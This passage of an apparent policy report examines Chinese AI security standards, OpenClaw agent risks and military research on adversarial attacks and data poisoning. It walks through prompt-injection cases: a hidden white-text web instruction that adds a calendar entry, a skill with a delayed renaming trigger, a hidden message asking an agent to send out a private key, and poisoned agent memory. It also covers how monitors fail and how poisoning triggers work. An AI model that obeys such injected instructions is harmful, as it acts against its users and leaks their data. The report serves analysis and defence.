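A lower tolerance would not help much. Even if a single bad item failed the dataset, the inspector would still miss the poison 99 times in 100, and almost every honest developer would fail because of ordinary bad content from the web. The poisoning check needs its own method and test. For example, an assessor could plant harmless trigger documents in a copy of the data and count how many the developer's tools find. Neither standard includes such a test.

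### Three versions of a framework

TC260 also publishes a broader document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It released the third version on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the work and that research institutes and companies took part. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into those inside AI systems, those that arise from their use, and wider effects on society. It also describes countermeasures and gives separate guidance to developers, deployers, operators and users.

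TC260 released the first version of the series, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, on 9 September 2024 to carry out a Chinese initiative on global AI governance. It already listed adversarial attacks, tampering and weak robustness among the risks inside AI, as well as risks from training data and supply chains, according to a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Version 2.0 followed in 2025. It extended the framework to effects on employment and ethics and added principles for trustworthy AI, according to Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, cited by the South Korean news site OhmyNews. On his account, attacks on models were not the main change in version 2.0, and version 3.0 concentrates on agents and robots that carry out tasks.

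Version 3.0 defines poisoning much more broadly than the data standard does. Its definition covers tampering with training data, which alters a model's parameters, and tampering with the sources a model uses when running, including knowledge bases, document collections, web pages and an agent's memory. A company could therefore follow every rule in the data standard and still face what the framework calls poisoning. The Apollo-9 is a borderline case, since its promoters published new pages rather than altering existing ones. OhmyNews reports that the framework discusses poisoning through GEO as a real case, so TC260 probably meant to include it.

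This broad definition matches how Chinese officials already use the word, but the clause names the two routes separately, unlike the MSS's category of "pollution at the source".

TC260 uses the heading "injection attacks" for attacks on the model itself, including adversarial examples, malicious instructions, backdoors and direct changes to a model's parameters. These need different defences. Monitoring inputs may stop a malicious instruction, but a developer has to examine the model or its training to find a backdoor before someone uses it. The harm mentioned in the clause is a model bypassing its safeguards and producing unlawful information, whereas a hospital would be more worried about a wrong diagnosis.

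A newer part of the framework, on robots and other machines that act in the world, covers physical attacks. Adversarial examples, interference with sensors and false signals can distort what such a machine perceives. That would include the stickers that sent a Tesla into the oncoming lane. The same clause covers blocked views and sudden changes of light, which are usually accidents. The drafters did not need to separate accidents from attacks, since *anquan* means both safety and security, but a manufacturer does because a car that copes with glare may still follow false lane markings.

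Two clauses in the document deal with supply chains. One covers flaws and backdoors in components such as development frameworks, software libraries and the plug-ins that agents use, which security engineers elsewhere would call a supply-chain risk. Only the other has "supply chain" in its title, and it is about politics. It accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services. OhmyNews considers it the most notable clause in the document because it treats American technology controls as an AI safety risk. Switching to Chinese suppliers would reduce that risk, but a developer would still have to check the new components for backdoors.

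TC260 is fairly even-handed about open-weight models, although Chinese companies promote them. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't repair every copy after a flaw is found. Closed models, however, are not easy for outsiders to audit, nor can outsiders easily adjust their rules. The framework also warns that poor synthetic data can cause errors to accumulate over successive models, which the data standard addresses with its record of AI-generated material.

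### Which texts bind, and who checks

Both standards' numbers begin with GB/T, which marks a recommended national standard. PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, an unofficial tracker, accordingly classes the service standard as guidance. A "shall" in a recommended standard states what a company must do to comply with that standard, but does not in itself create a legal duty.

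The service standard is only a recommendation, but in practice a company with a public chatbot can hardly ignore it. The CAC's 2023 rules for generative AI require services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. According to its introduction, the standard is aimed mainly at these services and supports filing, testing and evaluation. Officials can use it as a ready-made checklist. A factory that uses a model internally to find faulty parts has much less reason to follow it.

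The framework has less force than the standards. China's foreign ministry described version 3.0 as setting out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The framework's definitions may still matter, because TC260 also writes the standards and can use these definitions in the next standard.

The Cybersecurity Law does bind companies. China's legislature amended it in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting algorithm research, training data and computing power, along with ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but does not require developers to run any tests. The amendment also raised fines, to as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) when a security failure has especially serious consequences, such as disabling critical infrastructure. The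 law requires network products and services to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards. A recommended standard has no mandatory requirements, so the amendment did not make the 4,000-item sample legally required.

Binding rules on poisoning may come from regulations for particular products. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate human companions. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports that providers would have to clean and label their training data and prevent poisoning and tampering. The same provision would require them to use datasets that reflect socialist values and traditional Chinese culture. The South China Morning Post reported that rules for such services took effect in July 2026, but the final requirements may differ from the draft. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human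 control* reports that China is also preparing a mandatory national standard for agents.

Little is known about compliance. The CAC publishes the names of chatbots that have completed filing, but not their test results, so outsiders can't tell how many developers failed a sampling check or found a backdoor. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the service standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard requires a new internal assessment after every important update, and a company in a hurry might treat it as a formality.

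For technical reasons, a company also cannot at present prove that its model has no backdoor, although it can prove that it read 4,000 documents. An assessor therefore has to rely largely on the company's own records for the backdoor requirement. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, wrote in the preface to its January 2026 report on AI safety governance that defences for AI were still exploratory and that testing was becoming more difficult.

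## Securing AI agents

The rules for training data and chatbot answers largely don't cover OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, because the main danger is what it does. The open-source program appeared in November 2025, and Chinese users call it "the lobster" after its red logo. According to *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), users give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can gather research from several websites, draft emails, coordinate schedules and answer customers' enquiries.

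The AI agent OpenClaw needs extensive access to the user's computer. According to *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, from Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College, this access covers passwords, browser history, cookies, every file and folder, and API keys, the codes that let a program use an online service. OpenClaw can also shop online, control desktop programs and remember conversations from months earlier.

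The agent works in a loop. Its software gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and asks for the next one, until the model decides that the job is done. In symbols, the model draws action number t from

p(aₜ | u, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁; θ)

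where u is the user's request, o₁ to oₜ₋₁ are the results of the earlier actions and θ stands for the model's parameters. A chatbot with web search draws its answers in much the same way. Someone who wrote one of the pages the agent reads controls one of the o's, and can influence every action that follows.

The articles about the Apollo-9 wristband could only make a chatbot give bad advice, which a sensible user might ignore. An agent misled by a hostile page, however, may send a file to a stranger before the user notices. TC260 similarly warns in its governance framework that when an agent can run programs and change files, and its safeguards are weak, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations.

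Some of OpenClaw's problems have little to do with AI. Older versions accepted connections from any network by default, instead of only from the user's own computer. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS) checklist *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* adds that the program required no login by default and stored API keys in plain text. The Xiamen college cites a count of more than 135,000 copies detectable on the public internet in February 2026. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* puts the number above 340,000, though the two counts may have used different methods. NIST would class this kind of exposure as ordinary cybersecurity, and requiring a login fixes it, whereas no setting reliably stops prompt injection.

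### A hidden line on a hotel's website

Suppose an employee asks an agent to compare three hotels and email the result to a colleague. The third hotel's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to add an entry called "Pineapple" to the calendar for Friday. The employee would not see the instruction, but the agent would read it because it processes the page's text without the colours.

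After the agent opens the three pages, its input contains the employee's request, the prices and the line about the calendar, all as plain text. If the model treats that line as part of its task, it next creates the calendar entry. It then writes the comparison and sends the email as asked, so the employee has no reason to suspect anything until Friday.

The model's only mistake is following an instruction from a web page, and the damage depends on which tools it has. The hidden line would do nothing if the agent couldn't open the calendar, but if the agent can send files, an attacker could use a similar line to request one. In a test case from *ClawKeeper* (2026), a paper on defences for OpenClaw, a message in the office app Feishu contains a hidden instruction to send out a private key used to log in to other computers.

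Memory can make the effect last longer. An agent that saves "the user wants Pineapple entries on Fridays" as a note may still follow it weeks later, after the hotel's page is gone. TC260 counts this kind of tampering with memory as data poisoning.

Percentages that sound reassuring for a chatbot look worse for an agent that reads all day. Suppose a defence stops 99 percent of injected instructions, and an agent reads 200 pages that contain one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

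1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 percent. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a model that resists one wording will tend to resist it again. But an attacker can also try different wordings.

### A helpful skill with an extra step

A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent a new task. It typically consists of written instructions, sometimes with code. For example, a user might install a skill that copies receipts into a spreadsheet. Its instructions explain how to find the date and the amount, and end with a command to rename the spreadsheet "Pineapple" after every tenth receipt. The user tries the skill on three receipts, finds no errors and keeps it. A week later, the agent copies the tenth receipt and renames the spreadsheet.

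The delay works like a backdoor's trigger, since a short test doesn't activate the instruction. Unlike a backdoor in a model, the instruction is in readable text, and the user can remove it by deleting the skill. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026), which mainly presents a new attack on OpenClaw, classes such skills as indirect prompt injection. A malicious skill has an advantage over a web page because the user has chosen to install it and expects the agent to obey it.

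Reading a skill before installing it would expose the line about the tenth receipt. This check may not be enough if the skill downloads another script each time it runs, because the author can change that script after the inspection. Attackers exploit the same gap between inspection and use when they buy expired domains that an image dataset links to.

Malicious skills have already reached users. In February 2026, the security company Koi reported 341 of them on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Trend Micro reported skills that spread a program that steals data from Macs. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) cites both reports. Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in reporting threats, but others can check a list of named skills more easily than a general warning.

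An academic study cited in *Trojan's Whisper* reported a much larger figure. It examined 31,132 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 percent of them, or about 8,100. Most of these skills may not be malicious, because a vulnerability can be an honest mistake. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, warns that static analysis, which examines a skill's text and code without running it, can fail to distinguish malicious skills from bad practices and legitimate security tools. For example, a password-testing tool looks much the same whether it is used to break into a system or to check its security.

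### What the tests measure

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tests six OpenClaw-type agents with several underlying models. Its 205 test cases fall into 13 categories that follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about the target to stealing data and disrupting a business. The evaluation covers the agent's software as well as the model, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat could still carry it out once the software splits it into small steps.

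The 205 cases fall into 13 categories, an average of about 16 per category. If an agent falls for half of 16 attacks, the typical sampling error is about 13 percentage points. Small differences between two agents within one category therefore mean little, although the overall totals are more reliable.

The tests in *ClawKeeper* cover seven kinds of threat, and human annotators independently judge whether the defence succeeded in each case. Some cases involve no outside attacker. In one, a user asks for a summary of weekly notes that contain login details, which the agent must leave out. In another, the user orders a change that would let anyone on the computer edit the file listing its accounts, supposedly to fix a permission error. In a third, the agent is told to switch off its own security settings to "improve response speed".

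*ClawKeeper* combines protective skills, plug-ins and "watchers". Such layers fail in different ways. A protective skill made of written rules reaches the model as text, so the model may follow an injected instruction instead. A separate program that monitors the agent's actions is harder to manipulate this way, but it has to distinguish harmful actions from legitimate ones, and sending a file to an unfamiliar address could be either theft or what the user asked for.

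A defence that makes an agent refuse every task reduces the attack success rate to zero, but it also makes the agent useless. AgentDojo, a test environment described in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, therefore measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes with and without an attack, as well as how often attacks succeed.

Tool filtering protects an agent by limiting what it can do. Before reading anything from outside, the agent drops every tool it doesn't need for the task. For the hotel comparison it would keep the browser and email but drop the calendar, so the line about "Pineapple" would fail. But if the employee asks it to read a client's message and do what is necessary, whether it needs the calendar depends on a message it hasn't read yet. It must then keep the calendar and accept the risk, or drop it and perhaps fail at the task. According to the survey, filtering can reduce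 usefulness, and most studies of OpenClaw examine one kind of attack or one component at a time.

A Shanghai team has built AgentDoG, a small model that checks what agents do. According to *全球第三，领先OpenAI！上海团队研发出能发现安全漏洞的AI智能体* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻, it also diagnoses where a risk came from and why the agent acted as it did. The team saved money by training it on just over a thousand carefully chosen examples. It has about a thousandth as many parameters as a general large model and is said to reach 78.4 percent accuracy on complex risks, about the same as the leading models.

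The checker's 78.4 percent accuracy would be too low for an automatic alarm. If an agent took 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and the checker were equally accurate on harmful and harmless actions, it would catch about 78 of the harmful ones but also flag about 21,600 harmless ones.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | about 78 | about 21,600 |
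| Passed | about 22 | about 78,300 |

The checker raises about 275 false alarms for every real one and misses a fifth of the harmful actions. It may do better in practice, because the 78.4 percent figure may include naming the cause, which is harder than giving a verdict of safe or unsafe. A diagnosis would still help someone investigating an incident.

### From alerts to a binding standard

The national computer emergency team, CNCERT, issued its alert about OpenClaw on the evening of 10 March 2026. It called the default security settings "extremely fragile" and noted that major Chinese cloud platforms were offering one-click installation (China Daily, 2026). CNCERT also explained how a malicious instruction on a web page could make the agent leak sensitive information (The Hacker News, 2026). *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that improper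 installation and use had already caused serious security problems.

The industry ministry followed a day later. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) describes "six dos and six don'ts" from the ministry's vulnerability database, which cover office work, IT operations, personal assistants and financial trading. According to the full text on Huanqiu (环球网), companies should put OpenClaw on a separate part of their network, ban unapproved copies and keep complete logs. For software development, they should run the agent in a virtual machine or sandbox, closed off from the rest of the computer, and never give it administrator rights. They should also block dangerous commands and have a person approve important operations.

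This advice rests on least privilege, the old security principle of giving a program only the access it needs. Limiting access restricts what a hidden instruction can achieve, though it doesn't help the model spot one. It also takes away part of what people wanted from OpenClaw, since an agent that can't see most of the computer can't tidy it up. Human approval can fail because a user who has to approve 50 harmless steps a day may stop reading them and approve a harmful one.

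A further warning, on 环球网, covered the risks of using OpenClaw in factories. The agent might ignore an operator's legitimate orders or issue wrong ones, which could stop a production line or damage equipment. A malicious plug-in could steal industrial drawings. According to the warning, companies should in principle not give the agent system-level permissions. The warning also mentioned more than 80 known vulnerabilities. The Xiamen college had counted at least 110 by the end of February, so the two sources must have counted differently.

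On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association published guidelines for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Cloud providers matter because they can change the default settings for thousands of customers at once. The government also reportedly banned OpenClaw from office devices at state agencies, state-owned companies and major banks. That report is second-hand, from the Indonesian university UGM, and the ban may have been narrower than described.

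People who couldn't install the agent themselves also risked hiring a dishonest installer, who could add malware or copy their API keys from the start. Improving the model would not prevent this. Shanghai Jian Qiao University therefore warned students about strangers on social media who charged to install the agent.

The agent policy that the CAC and two other agencies issued in May moved from advising users to imposing duties on developers. According to The Standard, the policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour. Recovery has limits, because backups can restore deleted files but can't undo data theft. Under the policy, users should also know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say.

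Its clause on data poisoning is harder to apply to an agent than to a chatbot, because a developer can check the training data before release but not the web pages, skills and messages that a customer's agent will read afterward. If the clause covers these too, the developer will have to rely on limiting the agent's permissions and monitoring its actions.

At a CAC briefing on 1 September, Wang Lihong of its cybersecurity coordination bureau listed agents among five major security challenges. She said the risk was shifting from harmful content to autonomous action, according to Global Times. She named OpenClaw as an example because it can run commands and reach files and tools across networks. An attacker could turn such agents into "covert accomplices". She also said that many skills had turned out to be risky.

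Two weeks later, TC260's third governance framework divided the risks of agents into four groups. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Risk | What TC260 includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | stolen credentials, impersonation, excessive access | a thief copies an API key from a plain-text file |
| Reasoning and planning | misunderstood intentions, hijacked goals | a hotel's page adds a task |
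| Use of tools | hijacked or poisoned tools, contaminated results | a receipt skill has an extra step |
| Memory | distorted, contaminated or stolen memories | a false note from March affects a task in May |

The framework also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, which fills about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. Managing an agent's identity matters when its credentials are stolen. Deleting a hijacked agent doesn't lock out a thief who has already copied its API key, so the owner has to revoke the key. The UCAS checklist includes replacing all of the user's keys. Revoking access is much easier if the agent has its own account and keys, because revoking credentials it borrows from the user locks the user out too.

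TC260's framework is voluntary. But Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who compared its three versions, said in an interview excerpted by China Daily that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which the Cybersecurity Law would require developers to follow. Brian Tse, head of the consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

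The drafters can write simple tests for some of the problems, such as whether an agent requires a login, encrypts its keys and asks before deleting files. An assessor can check these in minutes. For prompt injection, the standard would need a set of test attacks, a maximum success rate for them, and a minimum share of ordinary tasks that the agent must still complete. Without that minimum, an agent that does almost nothing could pass. The assessor would also need new attacks for each round of testing, since developers could train their agents to resist the published ones.

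### Agents on the defending side

Chinese authorities are also testing whether AI can defend networks. Zerkalo, a news site in Azerbaijan, reports that 251 teams from 151 organisations took part in a national trial, in which they looked for vulnerabilities, detected attacks, analysed security logs and tried to spot suspicious activity by AI agents. The last task is the closest to the OpenClaw problem, because a hijacked agent uses its owner's permissions and its activity may look like an employee's normal work. Zerkalo gives no scores and doesn't name the organiser.

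The trial may have grown out of an AI cybersecurity testing initiative that CNCERT announced on 18 May under the guidance of the CAC and other agencies (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), but only the subject and timing connect the two. A separate contest in Hong Kong attracted 290 teams, 40 of which sent their own agents into a simulated battle between attackers and defenders on 23 August, according to 千龙网's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026).

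Better results are available for DoGNAVY, an agent that the team behind AgentDoG built with the Shanghai security company DARKNAVY on the open-weight model GLM-5.2. In August it came third on CyberGym, a ranking from the University of California, Berkeley, behind agents from Microsoft and Google. 上观新闻 reports that it solved 90.8 percent of 1,507 problems, one problem fewer than the agent in second place. Each problem gives the agent a large, unfamiliar program with a known flaw. The agent must find the flaw and show that it can be exploited. This skill helps attackers as much as defenders, and is largely unrelated to noticing a hidden line on a hotel's website. The Shanghai team acknowledged that real software doesn't come with a hint that there is a flaw to find.

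## Military research on attacking and protecting AI

Armed forces have more reason than most users to worry about attacks on machine learning, because in a war the other side is always trying to deceive them. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020) made this point in the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, writing that breaking into an enemy's systems is normal in war and that algorithms built on big data are still fragile when exposed to "toxic data". They added that great powers may still take the risk of using technology they don't fully trust, because none wants to fall behind its rivals.

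A target-recognition system is a classifier like the one for road signs, but it uses pictures from drones, satellites or radar, with labels such as "gun" and "fishing boat". An enemy can cover a gun with a pattern that makes the system miss it, or set up decoys that the system labels as guns. In an invented example, a system recognises 95 percent of guns in ordinary tests. The enemy has 20 guns, a pattern that lowers the rate to 50 percent, and 60 decoys that the system labels as guns 80 percent of the time.

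| Enemy's deception | Real guns flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flagged objects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| Pattern on the guns | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Decoys | 19 | 48 | 28% |
| Both | 10 | 48 | 17% |

In the last case, a commander who fires at everything the system flags wastes about five shots in six. The usual accuracy test would not reveal this because its pictures contain neither the pattern nor the decoys.

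Unlike the decoy, the pattern is an adversarial example in the strict sense, because it exploits a quirk of the model. A good decoy would also fool a human observer, and armies used decoys long before AI. An army that buys inflatable radar trucks hasn't necessarily learned how to attack a neural network, though writers on military AI often treat both decoys and adversarial patterns as ways to defeat AI.

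An enemy could also attack earlier, through the training data. In January 2022 an article from the U.S. Naval Institute warned that poisoned datasets could lead the United States to field unreliable or dangerous equipment. Seeing the data may be enough to plan an attack. Brian Sadler of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data*, said, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system." An attacker with the same data can train a substitute model and practise attacks on it.

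Accurate data can deceive. PLA Daily (2021) gave the example of the Normandy landings. Before the landings, the Allies sent two reconnaissance planes to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and they kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped. A program that estimated the landing site from the share of flights would have given Calais a two-thirds chance, and a check for forged records would have found nothing, because every flight was real. PLA Daily expected this kind of deception to target machines as well as people, in both peacetime and war. It advised commanders to collect data from several sources and verify it repeatedly. That helps less against an enemy who has arranged for all the sources to mislead, as the Allies did.

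### What Chinese military authors say about their own AI

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for CSET, Bresnick (2024) looked for such worries in Chinese-language journals. Bresnick searched CNKI, a Chinese journal database, for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". After discarding irrelevant results, Bresnick read the remaining 130 articles and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 mostly gave no affiliation. The most common affiliation was the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT).

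None of the study's search terms concerned adversarial examples or poisoning, so it shows how these subjects come up in a general debate about weapons and probably missed many technical papers on attacks.

Some authors wrote that neural networks trained on too little data remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. Others warned that an enemy could contaminate training data until a system became unusable, and that an army's data becomes harder to protect as it grows. They also worried that false targets and camouflage could fool China's own sensors. According to Bresnick, the US military has many similar concerns.

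The shortage of combat data is more specific to China, which hasn't fought a war for over four decades. Its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real combat, and researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data exists only on paper. More data from a real war might not solve the problem, because some authors doubted that anyone could label it reliably while the enemy was trying to deceive them. In the invented example with decoys but no pattern, if an army labelled all 67 flagged pictures "gun" and trained the next version of the system on them, 72 percent of those pictures would show decoys, and the enemy would have poisoned the training data without access to the army's computers.

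The authors suggested simulating battles, learning from small samples, adapting models trained on similar problems, and working with commercial firms. Some of these remedies give attackers new openings. A simulation contains only the tricks its designers thought of, and an adapted model may have a backdoor that survives retraining. Chinese researchers have already adapted Meta's Llama for military use. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, they found that its general-purpose training data left it weak on military strategy.

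These articles are useful evidence because their authors were writing for other Chinese specialists and had little reason to mislead them. But even PLA researchers may not know about its latest systems, and those who do are unlikely to describe them in a journal. Criticising the PLA openly can also damage a career, so Bresnick counted a recommendation to develop some technology as a sign that China lacked it. This rule could overcount the gaps, since an engineer who recommends more research on sensors may simply want a grant.

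### Poison in the well

Borrowing is normal throughout machine learning. An earlier CSET report, *Poison in the Well* (Lohn 2021), considered three resources that developers share: datasets, trained models, and the software libraries used to build both. When Google rebuilt its translation service around neural networks, engineers cut the program from 500,000 lines of code to 500. Those 500 lines relied on TensorFlow, a library with 2.5 million lines that most of its users have never read.

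In Lohn's simplest example of dataset poisoning, a data collector labels a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet", which a reviewer might catch. In a subtler experiment, researchers made tiny changes to correctly labelled pictures of frogs, and the resulting model mistook planes for frogs. Poison is even harder to find in a finished model, because the developer may not release the training data, or may release a clean dataset instead of the one used.

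Lohn argued that governments might attack these resources, since they had already attacked ordinary software in the same way. Intruders whom Lohn describes as Chinese altered the code of firewalls sold by Juniper Networks, an American network equipment company, and customers around the world installed the altered code. One change added a secret password that looked like debugging text and went unnoticed for two years. The attack shows a willingness to tamper with a supplier's product, but the firewalls were not machine-learning systems.

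An attacker who poisons a shared resource also risks harming their own side. On PyPI, a software distribution site, the American library TensorFlow had about 4 million downloads a month in early 2021, and PaddlePaddle, a Chinese rival, had about 4,300. These figures leave out other download sites, but they suggest that sabotaging TensorFlow would affect far more people, quite possibly including users in China. Lohn wanted governments to discuss which systems should be off limits, and urged the US government to avoid attacks that would drive rival nations away from shared platforms.

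### What Chinese researchers study

Chinese researchers, including some in the military, study attacks on AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) cites a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks among ways to disable an opponent's AI. Peter W. Singer of the American think tank New America wrote the article with Tye Graham. They also mention a 2024 study on defense, in which researchers designed a method for underwater drones to detect and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship.

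It is often hard to tell whether a paper has a military purpose. *Adversarial example generation, defense, and application*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, reviews attacks and three kinds of defence: adversarial training, detecting altered inputs, and removing the alterations. Most of the authors work at civilian universities, but two belong to a state key laboratory for mathematical engineering and advanced computing in Zhengzhou. The list of affiliations doesn't indicate whether the laboratory works for the armed forces. The paper discusses two applications, watermarking and hiding messages in pictures, which could have intelligence or commercial uses.

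Even a successful attack in a civilian paper is weak evidence of a military capability. The strength of the evidence depends largely on how researchers tested the attack, because one that works in one kind of test can fail in a more realistic one. In a digital test, they change the pixels of an image file and control the model's entire input. A test on a scale model adds a camera and real light, but the distances are short and the background is simple. In a field test, a full-sized vehicle has to stay hidden from a moving sensor in dust, rain and shadow.

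A military target may also face several sensors at once. A pattern designed to fool an ordinary camera doesn't hide an engine's heat, and radar may not detect the pattern at all. Defense One reports that the Chinese company Huaqin Technology sells camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors together, but the article gives no test results. Military attackers also usually can't query or download the enemy's model, whereas academics often choose a public model and tune their attack to it.

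These papers still matter to the PLA. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes the Chinese military's deliberate strategy of drawing on civilian universities and private companies. A paper from a civilian laboratory therefore shows that China has people who could work on a military version, but an analyst would need a contract, a military test or a fielded product to show that they have done so.

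### What the PLA plans to do

The evidence about plans is less direct. Defense One describes a concept called "counter-AI warfare", which PLA Daily set out in May 2025. It has three targets:

- Data: troops use decoys, false signatures and corrupted examples to mislead the enemy's sensors and models.
- Algorithms: they exploit weaknesses in how a model makes decisions.
- Computing power: they destroy data centres and communication links, or flood the enemy's systems with so much noise that the computers can't keep up.

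PLA Daily argued that attacking all three at once was the most reliable approach. Singer and Graham conclude that the PLA treats an opponent's AI as a set of targets and assigns work on attacking each one. They may be right, but a newspaper series is not an operational plan. The series seems to be a column that had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023, according to the introduction to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, and a column that long will include ideas that no unit ever adopts. Bresnick noted in 2024 that the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would use AI in war, and an earlier CSET study warned that even high-level plans are poor indicators of practice.

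Two exercises show more clearly that the PLA trains for deception on a battlefield with AI. At Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, a Red commander put out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The opposing Blue force, which used AI to help choose its targets, fired at the decoys and gave away its own positions. Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. In the other exercise, in August 2023, an air force drone regiment had to tell real targets from fake ones. Neither exercise required anyone to poison a dataset or calculate an adversarial pattern, and the Zhurihe decoys might have worked just as well against Blue's human observers.

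Purchase requests are another way to check Chinese military writing against practice. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA sought better recognition of camouflaged personnel, missiles that can better tell targets from background clutter, face recognition that resists spoofing, and ways to detect deepfakes, all of which would help it avoid being fooled. It also sought systems to make deepfakes and algorithms to interfere with communications, but these deceive people or jam radios. Probasco and colleagues describe no request for a tool to poison or fool an enemy's AI models.

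That absence proves little, since the requests were unclassified and the report covers only some of them. It largely leaves out robotics and autonomous vehicles, for example. But the PLA was surprisingly open about other sensitive subjects, such as offensive cyber operations and tracking satellites, so secrecy may not fully explain the absence. The requests also don't show which systems the PLA received or whether they worked.

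On this evidence, the PLA very probably intends to deceive enemy AI with decoys and false signatures. A plan to poison an enemy's training data is plausible, but the support for it comes mainly from articles and studies.

### The case for defence

Chinese authors often present this research as defensive. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, begin with the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure and define resilience as robustness, defence, recovery and the ability to improve after an attack. They write that China lacks an overall plan, tests systems in unrealistic conditions and pays too little attention to the resilience of large models. Their article is civilian, but PLA writers have similar concerns. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could come to depend on AI and amplify biases in its training data. It recommended adding deception to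 simulations so that officers learn when to overrule a machine. In 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei called for tight limits on AI in war and for humans to keep authority over life-and-death decisions.

The PLA has good reason to prepare a defence, because writers in Taiwan and the United States openly recommend attacking their adversaries' AI systems. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, Chang urges Taiwan's navy to use contaminated data and tactical deception against the PLA's AI. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' training data.

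A Defense One article argues that defensive testing tools such as RealAI's RealSafe also improve China's ability to attack AI systems. The same is true of such tools in any country. The article doesn't report that the PLA has used RealSafe against a foreign system.

### No public case of use

None of these sources reports that Chinese forces have poisoned or fooled a foreign military's AI. On 30 April 2026, Staheli (2026), a cybersecurity specialist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, told a US congressional commission in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a sophisticated adversary "could" infiltrate the data supply of American models. She said poisoning is not unique to Chinese models and did not accuse China of it. As an example, she described how an attacker might plant an invented phrase, "symphonic paradox", on websites so that it later triggers propaganda.

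Staheli was mainly concerned that many American developers start from overlapping copies of the web, often collected by the same organisation, so one successful attack on those copies could affect many models at once. She thought China's leading laboratories had more control over their data, although Chinese developers' reliance on translated and synthetic text may reduce this advantage.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for the Israeli institute INSS, claims that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". Its four main cases are Microsoft's Tay, the pro-Russian Pravda network, and two research demonstrations, one on web datasets and Wikipedia and the other on data about doses of the blood thinner warfarin. None involves China. The cases support the claim that poisoning works, but they provide little evidence about whether any army has used it.

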